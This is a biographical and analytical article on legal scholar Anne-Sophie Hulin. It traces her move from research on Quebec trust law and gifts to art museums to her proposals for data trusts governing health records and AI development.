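# Anne-Sophie Hulin: From Trust Law to Data Governance

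## Legal training and early research on trusts and gifts to museums

Anne-Sophie Hulin is a French and Canadian scholar of private law, which covers property, contracts, gifts and inheritance. Since February 2026 she has been a junior professor at Aix-Marseille University in France, on secondment from the Université de Sherbrooke in Quebec. Her best-known argument is that a Quebec trust can hold and supervise rights over personal data, but she began by studying how the law should treat gifts to charity, particularly gifts of art to museums.

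### How a trust works, and why civil lawyers resisted it

Most Western legal systems are based on either common law or civil law. Common law grew out of the decisions of English judges and prevails in England, most of the United States and most of Canada. Civil law descends from Roman law and keeps its main rules in a written code; France is the usual model. Quebec and Louisiana have civil codes inside countries where common law dominates, so their lawyers have had to fit common-law inventions, especially the trust, into civil law.

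In a common-law trust, one person (the settlor) transfers property to another (the trustee). The trustee becomes its legal owner and can sell or invest it, but must do so for the benefit of other people or for a purpose the law permits. The beneficiaries' interest is harder to define. In *Trust and Patrimony*, the trust scholar Lionel Smith describes it as a set of rights over the trustee's rights. The beneficiaries can enforce these rights against many outsiders who later receive the property, so they have more than a personal claim against the trustee.

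*Translating the Charitable Affectation in Private Law* (Hulin, 2016) explains two difficulties that civil lawyers had with the trust. The first is ownership. In the civil-law tradition, an owner has the whole right to use, enjoy and dispose of a thing, which leaves no obvious place for a trustee who holds the title and a beneficiary who benefits from the property. The second is the theory of patrimony, which comes from the French jurists Aubry and Rau. A patrimony is the sum of a person's assets and debts. On the classical theory, each person has exactly one and cannot set part of it aside for a separate purpose, which a trust requires.

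Quebec's older civil code had rules on trusts from 1888, but lawyers still disagreed about who owned the trust property. In 1982 the Supreme Court of Canada held, in *Royal Trust Co. v. Tucker*, that the trustee had a special kind of property right. The Civil Code of Québec, in force since 1994, departed from that view. Bohémier, in a study for Canada's Department of Justice, writes that the legislature wanted a trust on the English model that would still fit civil-law concepts, and so relied on the "patrimony by appropriation" (*patrimoine d'affectation*), a set of rights and obligations that has a stated purpose but belongs to no person.

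The trust that resulted is called the *fiducie*. Under article 1260 of the code, reproduced in Mondaq's *What wording in a will is required to create a testamentary trust*, the settlor moves property from his or her patrimony into a new one and dedicates it to a particular purpose, and a trustee agrees to hold and administer it. Article 1261, which Smith quotes, makes the new patrimony "autonomous and distinct from that of the settlor, trustee or beneficiary". None of the three has a real right in it (a right directly in a thing, of which ownership is the fullest), so nobody owns the property. One practical effect, as Lavery's *Nos chers voisins* notes, is that the property cannot be taken to pay the debts of any of them, except in cases of fraud on creditors.

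*Affectation* is the act of dedicating property to a purpose, and the word recurs throughout Hulin's work. Gidrol-Mistral and Popovici cite article 915 of the code, under which most property has an owner, either a person or the State, but some "is appropriated to a purpose" instead. In a fiducie, the purpose limits what the trustee may do, as an owner would elsewhere. Under the code, a trust is a social trust (*fiducie d'utilité sociale*) if its purpose is of general interest, such as culture, education or science, and profit is not its main object. It is "essentially a purpose trust", according to vLex's *The Canada Not-For-Profit Corporations Act And Quebec Trust Law*, and it needs no particular beneficiary.

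The French jurist Pierre Lepaulle had argued that the common-law trust was best understood as a patrimony by appropriation. Smith thinks Lepaulle misread it, because a common-law trust rests on the trustee's obligations and the trustee owns the property. If that is right, Quebec's fiducie serves many of the same purposes as an English trust but has quite different foundations, so an argument about one may not apply to the other.

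France introduced its own, much narrower fiducie only in February 2007. The settlor transfers assets to a trustee, who keeps them separate from his or her own property and manages them for a set purpose and a beneficiary. Only certain professionals, such as banks, insurers and (since a later reform) practising lawyers, may act as trustee. The decisive limit for Hulin's subject is article 2013 of the French Civil Code, which makes a fiducie void if the settlor intends it as a gift to the beneficiary, so a French collector cannot use one to give pictures to a museum.

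### Education and the years at McGill

Hulin studied law at Aix-Marseille for two years (2004-2006). After a preparatory year in Paris, she came ninth in the entrance competition for the École normale supérieure de Cachan, a selective state school, and studied law and economics there and at the University of Rennes 1 until 2009. She received a master's degree in comparative law from Panthéon-Assas in Paris in 2011, then completed a doctorate there under Marie Goré (2011-2019).

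The jury members' expertise reflected the range of fields the thesis covered. Smith, then at McGill University in Montreal, was a trust law scholar. Marie Cornu had written on the rules that keep cultural property off the market, Géraldine Goffaux-Callebaut on gifts and the art market, and Christophe Vernières on gifts that involve three persons. The jury passed the thesis with the highest distinction and recommended it for publication.

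Hulin did much of the work in North America. She studied charitable trusts, non-profit organisations and museum law at DePaul University in Chicago from May to July 2012 and at New York University in May 2013. In September 2013 she went to McGill as a visiting researcher at the Paul-André Crépeau Centre for Private and Comparative Law, and from 2014 to 2020 she was its assistant director. According to a biographical page, *Anne-Sophie Hulin*, her duties there included a bilingual dictionary of succession law. She also ran the centre's civil-law workshops. One cycle was on selflessness (*l'abnégation*) in civil law and another was on the public within the private, both close to the problems of the thesis. In 2017 she and the McGill jurist Robert Leckey edited a book on selflessness in civil law.

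### The thesis on gifts to art museums

Hulin wrote her doctoral thesis on how private law should classify a philanthropic gift to an art museum, comparing France, the United States and Quebec. It was published as a 486-page book in July 2022.

Hulin (2022), in *La philanthropie au profit des musées d'art*, describes how French museums wanted donations on a North American scale and the legislature responded with tax incentives. Donations grew massively, but the legal framework around them stayed incomplete, and she believes people underestimate how much that framework matters to donors. With the tax breaks now in dispute, she looks for other legal means of making gifts attractive and durable, which first requires settling what kind of legal act such a gift is.

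Hulin (2022) refers back to the book in a later article on cultural objects, *Les lieux du droit et les objets culturels*, which includes some of the book's answers. A gift to a museum can serve the donor's interests as well as the public's. Some contemporary artists, she notes, give works to museums to raise their market price. Civil lawyers generally dislike clauses that forbid an owner to sell, but they accept such a clause more readily when it serves a purpose of general interest, because it then becomes a means of achieving that purpose.

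An episode in the same article shows how much tax still matters. In June 2018 Canada's Federal Court read the phrase "national importance" narrowly, so that works with no direct link to Canada no longer qualified for the certificates that give donors their tax advantage. Several gifts to museums fell through before the Federal Court of Appeal reversed the ruling in 2019. Hulin wants better private law in addition to tax relief, so the episode doesn't refute her, but it does suggest that donors notice tax relief first.

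### Translating charity into private law

Hulin set out the theory behind this work in the 2016 article, which began as a paper at Louisiana State University in April 2014. In the article, "translation" means turning the everyday idea of generosity towards the public into legal concepts. Hulin says that philanthropy, in legal terms, means transferring property for nothing in return and dedicating it to a charitable purpose. She calls this combination "charitable affectation", her English translation of *affectation d'intérêt général*, an expression she developed in her doctorate.

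The article is abstract, so it helps to picture a collector who wants to keep a painting on public view by giving it to a museum.

An ordinary gift is *intuitus personae*: the donor gives because of who the recipient is. The collector, however, does not want to enrich the museum and does not know who its visitors will be. The gift is for the cause, or in Hulin's phrase *intuitus causae*. Such a gift fits poorly into civil law, which defines a right as something a person has in their own interest. Lawyers therefore have to pretend that the museum is the person the collector meant to benefit, which Hulin regards as a plain misconception. She proposes to recognize three parties: the donor, the beneficiaries, and between them a recipient who must carry out the purpose and is constrained by the other two.

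In the United States the collector can get this structure from a charitable trust. The trustee, who may be the museum, takes title to the painting and must use it for the public. In many common-law systems an attorney general can go to court for that public, since no single visitor has an obvious claim. (Louisiana has charitable trusts too, but its legislature put them in a separate Trust Code, outside the Civil Code.)

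In France the collector would normally make a gift with a charge, a gift on condition that the museum exhibits the work. The charge is an obligation between donor and museum. It can include the public only through stipulation for another, a contract device in which one party promises the other to do something for a third. Hulin doubts that this can work when the third party is an indeterminate group of people. The donor can demand that the museum exhibit the work, and the donor or the heirs can ask a court to revoke the gift, which would return the painting to the donor. But nothing guarantees that they will act for the public rather than for themselves.

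A more ambitious French collector could set up a foundation. This creates a new legal person, and the State must recognise its public utility through a procedure that involves the Interior Ministry and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court. Hulin objects that creating a legal person turns a gift to a cause back into a gift to a person, and that the State ends up controlling what began as a private initiative.

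In Quebec, the collector can put the painting into a social trust. The painting then leaves the collector's patrimony without entering anyone else's, and trustees administer it for the purpose of exhibition. Hulin stresses that the trustees have powers over the painting but do not own it, because an owner, unlike the holder of a power, may act selfishly. The trust does not need State approval. Hulin calls this arrangement "the most faithful transcription of philanthropy in law". She adds that the Quebec trust, unlike the common-law one, seems to need no actual beneficiaries. That contrast is sound for private trusts but weaker here, because a common-law charitable trust also serves a general purpose rather than particular beneficiaries.

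French scholars have proposed a less drastic alternative, which she treats with some sympathy. They argue that ownership can be restricted and still be ownership, as it already is when several people own a thing in common, so the museum could simply own the painting for a purpose. This would loosen the idea of absolute ownership, which Quebec protected by creating a second way of holding property beside it. The French proposal exists only in scholarly commentary, and the French Civil Code still defines ownership as the most complete right to enjoy and dispose of things.

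Supervision is the weak point of Quebec's trust law. The code allows any "interested" person to sue over the execution of a trust, and Hulin asks whether that includes any museum visitor, and whether a visitor would risk the legal costs. The code also provides for outside supervision by a person or body that the law designates, but nobody had set this up for social trusts. She recommends that civil-law systems learn from the attorneys general and charity commissions of the common law. This is in slight tension with her praise of the Quebec trust for keeping public law out, though she concedes that charity is a hybrid of private initiative and public benefit.

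Hulin acknowledges a larger difficulty, which is that hardly anyone was using the charitable trust. Most Quebec charities are non-profit corporations, and she describes the bar as almost ignoring the trust. She blames the legislature for leaving the nature of the trustee's power and the beneficiary's interest undefined, and suspects historical and cultural causes too. She relies on codes and commentary, without interviews or counts of gifts, so she makes a good case that the trust fits charity in principle but cannot establish why donors didn't use it.

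### What a museum may do with its collection

The 2016 article also states that the Quebec trust "made gifts with charges useless". In the later article on cultural objects, however, Hulin writes that gifts are the main way collections grow, and that they very often come with a clause forbidding the museum to sell. A gift with such a clause is a gift with a charge, so donors evidently still find this device good enough, even though the trust was supposed to have displaced it.

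Donors have reason to want some protection, because museums in Quebec can sell works from their collections. The statute governing the three national museums allows it, and private museums, which are the great majority, can sell as any owner can. A no-sale clause prevents the sale of a particular work, although in principle the clause must be temporary and have a serious and legitimate reason. Where there is no clause, professional ethics provide much of the protection. The code of the International Council of Museums treats disposal as exceptional and reserves the proceeds, in principle, for new acquisitions. A museum that breaks such rules risks losing its accreditation, loans from other museums and its donors, and Hulin concludes that the legal right to sell is close to a façade. In 2018 the National Gallery of Canada sent Chagall's *La Tour Eiffel* to auction in New York to pay for a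 painting by Jacques-Louis David that might otherwise have left the country. It withdrew the Chagall after an outcry, with help from an anonymous donor.

French law goes to the other extreme. Works in public collections are inalienable, and a museum can release one only after a formal declassification, on the ground that the object has lost its public interest. Hulin calls these rules very protective, perhaps too protective. In a 2019 chapter, *Questioning the Inalienability of French Museum Collections*, she had looked for inspiration in the American public trust doctrine, under which government holds certain resources, classically navigable waters and the land beneath them, as a trustee for the public. She later cites the chapter for the point that North American museums accept some sales as part of managing a collection well. On that view, a museum has to justify a sale by its duty to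 the public.

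## Posts and research on data since 2020

Hulin moved from studying museum gifts to studying data in 2020, applying trust law to both. That year she stepped down as assistant director of McGill's Crépeau Centre and began to teach trust law part-time at the Université de Sherbrooke, though she ran the centre's succession-law dictionary until 2021. According to her CV, she also received 2,875 Canadian dollars in 2020 to study data trusts in Quebec civil law. The grant came from the Chambre des notaires du Québec, the professional body of Quebec's notaries, who draw up wills, trusts and property deeds. The chamber had previously given the dictionary up to 40,000 dollars in a single year. The 2020 grant helped to pay for Hulin's first long article on data trusts, as she acknowledges in *De la fiducie de données en droit civil québécois* (Hulin, 2021).

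A data trust, in the strict sense, is a trust that controls who may use a pool of data and for what. TIESS (2020), a Quebec social-economy organisation that was working with Hulin by December 2020, found that people also use the term loosely, for bodies based only on contract and for almost any arrangement that makes sharing data more trustworthy. Hulin uses it to mean a fiducie under the Civil Code.

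According to Hulin's profile on the website of a University of Ottawa research chair, her thesis led her to study "legal acts and institutions that promote the general interest in private law". Medical records, like paintings in a museum, can be useful to many people besides the institution that holds them, and the law may need to stop that institution from treating them purely as its own. The comparison is limited because a collector owns the painting and chooses to give it, whereas patients hand over information because they need treatment, and it is doubtful that they own it.

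### The dispute over Quebec's health insurance records

Hulin's early public proposal for a data trust concerned the Régie de l'assurance maladie du Québec (RAMQ), the province's public health insurer, which holds records on most residents. Researchers could already apply to use these records. According to RAMQ (2015), they needed prior authorisation from the Commission d'accès à l'information, Quebec's privacy regulator, and could use the information only in the field of health and social services.

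In August 2020 it emerged that the economy minister, Pierre Fitzgibbon, wanted to give drug companies access to the records to attract them to Quebec. Most accounts of his words come from people who took a side. In the press release *Vente des données de la RAMQ* (2020), the left-wing opposition party Québec solidaire said he called the plan a "winner" and told a parliamentary committee that a sale could happen in three days or in three years. In the opinion piece *Efficient sharing of data saves lives*, the free-market think tank IEDM said he wanted the companies to "come and play in our flower beds".

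In Québec solidaire's *QS réclame une commission parlementaire* (2020), two members of the opposition party complained that the public had learned of the plan only because the minister let it slip. They also asked what Quebec could do once a foreign company had the data, since they believed Canada's new trade agreement would stop the province from keeping personal data within its borders. In *Partage des données médicales*, the medical archivists' association AGISQ asked about patients' consent and said the government had no clear policy.

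The life-sciences industry wanted easier access. Montréal InVivo, which represents the sector in Montreal, had met Fitzgibbon on 17 August and agreed that the matter was very important. The think tank found his remark tactless but his idea basically right, and pointed to Israel, which had shared health data at the start of the pandemic.

The opposition asked for committee hearings on "the sale or gift" of the data (translated from Assemblée nationale du Québec, *Documents tabled under the order to the committee*, 2020), and the government refused on 23 September. But a sale, a gift and supervised access are different. Once a company has its own copy of the records, Quebec has to rely on contracts and privacy law to control how it uses them. If the company has to work on the insurer's systems, the insurer can watch what it does and cut off its access.

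On 1 September, during the dispute, Hulin and Antoine Cossé published an opinion piece in the Montreal daily *Le Devoir* calling for a data trust at the RAMQ. A trust over the insurer's records could transfer decisions about access from a minister who wants to attract investment to trustees who must serve a fixed purpose. How much this protects patients depends on the purpose, since a trust for developing Quebec's life sciences might give access to the companies that alarmed the opposition.

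McAdams-Roy, Després and Déziel (2021), in *La gouvernance des données dans le domaine de la santé*, examined whether Quebec could set up a trust for health data. They concluded that Quebec's trust law was well suited to this purpose, because it puts strict duties on trustees and lets other people supervise them. The law offers less control over outsiders who would use the data, so the trustee would have to bind them by contract.

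They found one problem that could invalidate the trust. The patrimony of a trust consists of property, and property has to be something that people can appropriate. Personal data have so far fallen under the right to privacy, which is not property and nobody can transfer. On that view, neither the data nor a right to use them can go into a trust, so a court might decide in a lawsuit that no trust existed. Hulin addresses this problem in her 2021 article.

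The government, meanwhile, dealt with access by statute. On 17 September 2020 Quebec's chief scientist asked the province's commission on ethics in science and technology for an opinion on private and non-profit access to government data, especially in health. The commission adopted its answer in April 2022. Cliche, Nantel and Pelletier (2023), in *Mériter et renforcer la confiance des citoyens*, did not rule out companies, but recommended that:

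- access must contribute to the public interest;
- projects with any private funding should face stricter criteria;
- uses such as promoting products or changing people's insurance contracts should always lead to refusal;
- committees, rather than a single official, should decide;
- people should be able to refuse the use of their records in any research project.

A careful settlor might write much the same conditions into a data trust. The commission wanted them in public rules.

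The Quebec government introduced Bill 19, on health information, in December 2021. For private-sector researchers, the government planned a "trusted third party" to receive and process requests, according to CTV News' *Quebec tables bills to make sharing health information more efficient*. This role resembles that of a data trustee, though it would rest on a statute rather than on trust law. Bill 19 was never adopted, and Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Quebec aims to improve access to patient records* (2022) describes its replacement, Bill 3, as a slightly modified version. Bill 3 became law in 2023.

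### From health records to AI

On 24 November 2020, Hulin and Pierre Trudel, a law professor at the Université de Montréal, debated online whether the data trust was the right legal vehicle for governing AI's development. Trudel had written about the value of health data in *Le Devoir* a week before Hulin's piece appeared there. The university's Cyberjustice Laboratory, which studies law and digital technology, hosted the debate and published Hulin's introduction to the Quebec data trust on its blog on 26 November.

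Hulin calls data the raw material of AI. Because developers need data to build their systems, a trustee who controls a valuable pool of data can set conditions on what developers do with it, unless they can get suitable data elsewhere.

The article gives the 2020 dates for the debate and the introduction, and the CV confirms the date of the debate. *Publications Anne-Sophie Hulin*, a list on the Ottawa chair's website, dates both to November 2019, which would mean she was working on data trusts well before the RAMQ dispute. The CV dates the notaries' grant only to 2020, so it is unclear whether the grant or the dispute came first.

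In March 2021 Hulin began working on data full-time as a postdoctoral researcher at ANITI, an AI research institute in Toulouse, and in the civil law section of the University of Ottawa. Her supervisor was Céline Castets-Renard, a scholar of digital law who held research chairs in both places. Hulin studied what data trusts and similar legal arrangements could contribute to responsible AI. At Ottawa she founded and directed the Data Trust Lab (2021-2022) to spread information about data trusts. Castets-Renard's chair there hosted the lab. Hulin also taught the law of personal and health data in Toulouse.

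The post widened her research to European law and to AI law as a whole. She and Castets-Renard wrote two short articles on the European Union's plans for a data market, published in 2021 and 2022. Hulin also led one part of Castets-Renard's comparison of AI law in Canada, the European Union and the United States. Canada's social sciences research council gave $250,000 for the comparison.

The postdoctoral post ended in May 2022, and on 1 June Hulin became an assistant professor of private law at Sherbrooke. Her main course there was a 72-hour class for 130 students on property law, the field her ideas about data came from. She also joined the university's committee of AI experts in 2023 and set up an artist's residency on law, art and AI with Sporobole, an art centre. In 2025 the faculty's law review published a special issue on law and technology that she co-edited, including her long article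 on the social function of personal information.

### OBVIA and the chair on social justice and AI

OBVIA, the Observatoire international sur les impacts sociétaux de l'IA et du numérique, supported much of this work. It is a research network based at Université Laval in Quebec City that studies how AI and digital technology affect society. It funds studies (including the one by McAdams-Roy and colleagues), holds conferences and publishes guides for the public. Its researchers work in thematic groups, or axes, on subjects such as law, ethics and democracy, and smart cities.

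Hulin co-led the axis on law, cybersecurity and cyberjustice from January 2024 to February 2026. With Vincent Gautrais, a specialist in digital law at the Université de Montréal, she wrote the axis's chapter in OBVIA's 2024 survey of the effects of AI. They also ran an online series in which authors presented books on cybercrime and on the geopolitics of digital technology.

Hulin held the chair on social justice and AI from September 2022 to July 2024, alongside her Sherbrooke post. The chair's partners were OBVIA, the Abeona Foundation in France and the École normale supérieure (ENS-PSL) in Paris. It was a two-year research programme with 95,000 dollars for research and 15,000 for travel. She was also a visiting professor at Laval for most of that time.

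The chair studied how to govern data that organisations share for the general interest, and whether such sharing could promote social justice. The general interest had also been central to the thesis on museums. In the 2022 article *La gouvernance des données en droit civil québécois*, Hulin asks how to keep the collective use of data from causing more violations of people's rights, and points out that projects can face public distrust even when they aim to serve the general interest.

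The chair began with three lunchtime talks in late 2022, on sharing public and private data, on big data and on the quality of health data. In 2023 Hulin and her assistants published short pieces on legal models for sharing data, the difference between "public interest" and "general interest", people's control over their own information, and Indigenous data governance. Another piece covered the European Health Data Space, the European Union's scheme for using health records across borders, including for research. The RAMQ dispute had also raised the question of whether records from patients' care should serve other purposes.

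Hulin also wrote about health in a 2023 article for the journal *Éthique publique* with Émilie Guiraud, Justin Lawarée and Lyse Langlois. The article covers what is at stake in sharing and pooling health data for socially responsible innovation. Guiraud worked at OBVIA and assisted the chair, and Langlois edited OBVIA's 2024 survey.

The closing conference took place at the ENS in Paris on 8 February 2024, with 90 people attending in person or online. Its subject was what place remains for the general interest as the debate moves from data governance to AI. OBVIA published the proceedings that year in French (36 pages) and English. In April the chair held a smaller event on the legal status of works made with AI. The speakers included Géraldine Goffaux-Callebaut, who had sat on Hulin's thesis jury.

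The chair's work, as Hulin lists it, consisted of legal analysis and public discussion. Such work can clarify which models exist and what the law allows, but only trials or data on outcomes can show whether sharing makes anyone better off. The chair ended in July 2024, although some web pages, such as the author page at Policy Options, still call Hulin its holder.

### The move to Aix-Marseille

Hulin is on secondment from Sherbrooke to the law faculty at Aix-Marseille, where she holds a junior professorship from 2 February 2026 to 1 February 2029. She taught a short master's course there on the norms that govern AI in autumn 2025.

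Her talks in early 2026 went beyond data trusts. On 12 February she spoke about national archives and AI, and how archives can open their collections without losing their way. Two other talks dealt with intimacy: a seminar at Sherbrooke on "artificial intimacy", and a talk in Montreal on 20 April about how the law should protect people's sexuality in the age of AI. She also still works on trust law, and has been writing new versions of the entries on trusts and foundations in *JurisClasseur Québec*, a legal reference work, with the Quebec trust scholar Alexandra Popovici and another lawyer.

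## The legal argument for a data trust in Quebec

Hulin set out her case for a Quebec data trust at length in a *McGill Law Journal* article dated December 2021. In this preliminary study, she tries to show that trust law suits the problems of the data market, and leaves much of the work of fitting it to privacy law for later.

### Why consent and ownership fall short

Quebec's privacy law relies mainly on consent, which is supposed to let people control their information by deciding who may collect it and why. Hulin thinks this no longer works well. Online services collect data almost routinely, and by one estimate she cites, a user with a graduate degree would need at least 244 hours to read all of these services' policies. People often accept the policies because they can hardly do without the service. Their consent is then neither free nor informed, although the law requires both.

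Consent also leaves each person to deal with a company alone. One person's data are worth almost nothing, and the value comes from combining many people's data. Doing so can also reveal things that nobody agreed to disclose. Hulin gives the example of Facebook "likes", from which researchers inferred users' gender, age, ethnicity and religion.

Hulin objects to some scholars' proposal to make people the owners of their data, because each person would own something of little value and would still have to bargain alone. Ownership is also an exclusive right, whereas any number of people can use the same data at once. Her deeper objection is that treating data as an ordinary asset would obscure the fact that privacy law protects a person's freedom and identity.

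### From beneficiaries to purposes

The idea of using a trust came from common-law countries. Hulin traces it to Lilian Edwards, who in 2004 suggested using trusts to restore consumers' confidence in online commerce. Little came of this until 2016, when Neil Lawrence, an expert in machine learning, proposed data trusts. In his version, the people the data come from are the settlors. Trustees manage the data for them under the conditions of the trust, and are responsible for making sure everyone respects those conditions. Because the trustees control a large pool of data, they can also bargain with companies in a way that individuals can't.

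The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, then pointed out a legal problem with data trusts, which usually serve a purpose, such as sharing data safely, rather than particular people. Common law courts generally refuse to recognise a trust for a purpose, because without beneficiaries nobody can make the trustee carry it out. The main exception is the charitable trust, which a public authority supervises. The institute concluded that a data trust in the strict sense would work only for educational purposes, including research and innovation, unless a statute allowed more. Many supporters of data trusts turned to contracts and cooperatives instead, and often called these data trusts too.

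Quebec does not have this problem, because article 1260 of its Civil Code, in the English text that Sun Life reproduces, requires a settlor, a trustee and "a particular purpose", but no beneficiary. Articles 1268 and 1269 allow trusts for private purposes, including profit, and article 1270 allows social trusts. Hulin thinks a social trust would suit health data, city data and scientific research. A company could use a private trust to guarantee how it will use its customers' data, and a profit-making one might pay people for their data.

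Hulin adds that privacy law is also organized around purpose. Under Quebec's *Act respecting the protection of personal information in the private sector* (Légis Québec, 1993), a business must decide why it wants information before collecting it, may collect only what that purpose requires, and must tell the person concerned. In a fiducie, a court can also judge the trustee's conduct against the purpose. A trustee who let a company use data for something else could therefore breach both the trust and privacy law.

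A data trust needs a precise purpose. Hulin says a trust "to protect privacy" would be too vague, since people can consent only to specific purposes. Each trust would have to fit a certain kind of data and certain uses, so there can be no standard form, which she admits is a practical drawback. The code lets social and private trusts last forever, but she advises against this for data trusts because their purpose could go out of date and the code makes it hard to change.

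The common-law obstacle is smaller than this comparison suggests, because a trust can name the people the data is about as its beneficiaries, much as Lawrence wanted. Quebec's solution also has a drawback, because the trustee of a social trust serves its purpose, whereas a trustee with beneficiaries owes loyalty to them. If the purpose is medical research, a trustee might properly approve a study that many of the patients dislike. The settlor can prevent this by writing limits into the deed, but the patients then depend on how well those limits are drafted.

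### Whether rights over personal data can enter a trust

Article 1260 also requires the settlor to transfer "property". This raises again the most serious doctrinal difficulty from the debate over health records, that personal data fall under the right to privacy and so may not count as property. Article 1261, under which nobody owns what is in the trust, does not help, because only property can be placed in the trust.

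Hulin answers by separating a right from its exercise. The patient keeps the right to privacy but places in the trust the exercise of certain rights over the data, such as the power to allow their collection, sharing or erasure. She compares this with a claim for damages for a violation of privacy, which can pass to a person's heirs even though the right to privacy cannot. Lawyers have also long debated how far people may commercialise their name and image. In her view, a person who lets a trustee exercise a right has used that right without giving it up.

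The comparison with damages is limited because a data trustee would receive much more than a claim to money for a past wrong. The trustee would make continuing decisions about living people's private information, and Hulin cites no court decision that accepts transferring that power. She also points out that companies already trade personal data on a world market, but this shows only that the data have economic value, and the law may still refuse to treat them as property.

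She gives a practical reason for wanting the answer to be yes. If data trusts could hold only non-personal data, she would see much less point in them. In her conclusion, she calls the premise debatable but perhaps necessary.

In *Protection de la vie privée dans le contexte des plateformes en ligne*, Albert-Rochette, Lavis and Meunier (2023) reject data trusts as a realistic answer to the power of online platforms. But they agree with Hulin that Quebec's patrimony by appropriation suits data particularly well, because nobody has to own the data.

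Hulin writes that the settlor can start the trust with any kind of property, including money, and that people can add rights over data later. This reduces the risk that a court would find no trust at all. If a court later held that the data rights could not be transferred, the trust would still hold money, which it needs anyway to pay its costs. It would, however, have lost its main use.

### What the trustee may do

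Under article 1278, the trustee has exclusive control of the trust's patrimony and may exercise all the rights in it, but does not own it, as with a painting in a social trust. The trustee must be prudent, diligent, honest and loyal, avoid conflicts of interest, and account regularly for his or her actions. Under article 1290, the settlor, a beneficiary or any other interested person can go to court to make the trustee perform these duties.

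People could get part of this by appointing an agent by contract to manage their data. But the law of agency assumes that the person who appoints the agent will supervise them, and gives that person little except the power to dismiss the agent and demand an account at the end. People who don't have time to read privacy policies won't have time to supervise an agent. Hulin therefore prefers the stricter duties that the code places on anyone who administers another's property. These duties also apply outside trusts, so she relies on combining them with a separate patrimony that the trustee can use only for its purpose.

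### An invented example: health records and a laboratory

In an invented example, an association of people with a rare lung disease uses a gift of money to set up a social trust under article 1270. The trust's purpose is research to diagnose the disease earlier. Three thousand patients then put the right to decide who may use copies of their medical records into the trust. The association wants to be a trustee. Article 1275 allows this only if the association acts together with a trustee who is neither a settlor nor a beneficiary, so it appoints a privacy lawyer and a data scientist as co-trustees.

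A laboratory asks to use the trust's records to train an AI model that detects the disease in chest scans. The trustees first check whether this serves the trust's purpose. It does, so they decide which records the laboratory needs and on what terms it can use them. They might require it to work on the trust's computers and forbid it from using the model to set insurance premiums. If the laboratory had wanted the records for advertising, the trustees would have had to refuse, however much it offered to pay.

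The three thousand patients consent once to a framework, which the trustee then applies to each request, so nobody asks them about the laboratory. Hulin calls this agreement "meta-consent", a term from the bioethicists Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm. The patients can ask the trustee what is happening to their records and object to it. Hulin concedes that this control is only indirect, but thinks it could be more effective than the control people have now.

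Quebec law now calls for a separate consent request for each purpose. Hulin wrote the article before the province reformed its privacy law in September 2021 through what is usually called Law 25. She accepts in a footnote that meta-consent conflicts with this part of the bill, but says in her opening note that the reform does not radically affect her argument. According to Lavery, some of the new rules applied from September 2022 and most from September 2023.

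Section 14 of the private-sector act, as updated to December 2025, requires consent to be "clear, free and informed" and given for specific purposes, with a request for each one. The act also requires express consent before a business passes sensitive information, such as medical records, to anyone else, unless the act permits the disclosure. So the association could not ask patients to agree to "future medical research" in general, but it could list a few precise purposes, including training diagnostic models, and ask patients to accept or refuse each. Hulin's trust could still work in this form because she already wanted a precise purpose. It would lose some of the convenience that made meta-consent attractive, since the association would have to go back to the patients for a new kind of project.

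Section 12 of the statute lets a business use information for research without consent if the research requires that use and the information no longer identifies anyone directly. A company that holds suitable records can therefore do some research on them itself without a trust. Hulin's trust is stricter in this respect because it always requires consent. She contrasts it with a 2020 federal bill that would have let data trusts share such information without consent.

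Which statute applies depends on who holds the records. The private-sector act excludes health information held by a health body or on its behalf, so the hospital's own files come under Quebec's separate law on health information. The trustees' copies would probably come under the private-sector act, unless the trustees hold them on the hospital's behalf.

Suppose one patient withdraws. The act requires a business to tell people that they may withdraw their consent, and Hulin argues that a trust that refused to let people leave would go against the basic idea of privacy law. She wants the deed to allow withdrawal, even though the pool may shrink. The trustees can remove the patient's records and stop new uses of them, but the laboratory has already trained its model on those records, and deleting them does not change the model. Trust law does not settle whether the laboratory must retrain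 it, so the trustees' contract with the laboratory should already cover this.

Albert-Rochette and colleagues see another problem with withdrawal, because information about one person is often also about others. They are writing mainly about social networks, but the problem applies here too. DataGuidance explains that under Quebec's health-information law, health information includes a person's family history. A patient who joins the trust may reveal a sister's illness without asking her, and one who leaves may take out information another member wanted to share.

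The same critics argue that a data trust brings back the problem of consent it is meant to solve. People who cannot understand a privacy policy now have to understand a trust, and perhaps choose among several. This seems a stronger objection to a general trust for everything people do online than to the lung-disease trust, where patients read one document about a subject they know well and someone with the right expertise examines each request. Most people's data are not tied to such an obvious community.

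### Who sets up the trust, and who runs it

In the example, patients organised the trust themselves. Lawrence and the legal scholar Sylvie Delacroix argue that data trusts should generally begin this way, from the bottom up, so that the people the data describe are both settlors and beneficiaries. They fear that a trust set up by the companies that collect the data will not change the balance of power.

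Hulin accepts that Quebec law could allow individuals to pool their data in a trust but doubts that it would work. A trust has bargaining power only if it holds a great deal of data, and individuals would rarely gather enough without a large collective effort. She also thinks that a Quebec trust can pursue the same aims from the top down, since the purpose binds the trustee whoever created the trust. This second argument is weaker, because whoever creates the trust also writes its purpose, and a company is unlikely to write one that costs it much money. Hulin leaves open how anyone would persuade organisations to create data trusts.

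Trustees may also be hard to find. Hulin would prefer a trust company, mainly because of insurance, but expects it to be expensive. Otherwise she recommends a panel that includes data scientists and lawyers. She also suggests notaries, because they know trusts and must be impartial. Their professional chamber helped pay for the article. Albert-Rochette and colleagues ask who would accept personal liability for such complicated decisions without being able to profit from them. They suspect the members would have to pay, and that the trusts with the best protection would cost the most. Hulin says the business model remains unsolved.

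### Who watches the trustee

Supervision was the weak point of the social trust when Hulin wrote about gifts to museums, and it remains so for data trusts. Under article 1287, the Public Curator is the outside supervisor for private trusts, but Hulin thinks its work has little to do with data. Social trusts still had no outside supervisor. The privacy regulator or the human rights commission could take on the role, but the legislature would have to change their mandates, and Hulin doubts that either had the money.

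The patients could use article 1290, since they clearly have an interest in what happens to their records. Hulin calls this right hypothetical for now, because a patient would have to know what the trustees were doing, understand it and recognise that it was wrong. A class action would be better than separate lawsuits, but it would depend on the same knowledge.

That leaves the settlor to supervise the trustee. When the settlor is also a trustee, Hulin expects the independent trustee required by article 1275 to keep watch over the settlor. She may be too optimistic, because the settlor can choose a friendly one. When the settlor is not a trustee and has no reason to complain, Hulin concedes that the trustee may escape all control.

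In *Can we trust trust-based data governance models?*, van der Sloot and Keymolen raise the same problem and two others about trust-based models in general. They see the appeal of having somebody act for citizens, who cannot check the thousands of organisations that process their data. But they ask who ensures that the trusted party deserves that trust, whether such models add to existing legal protection or offer a way around it, and what happens when the interests of the people concerned conflict with those of society.

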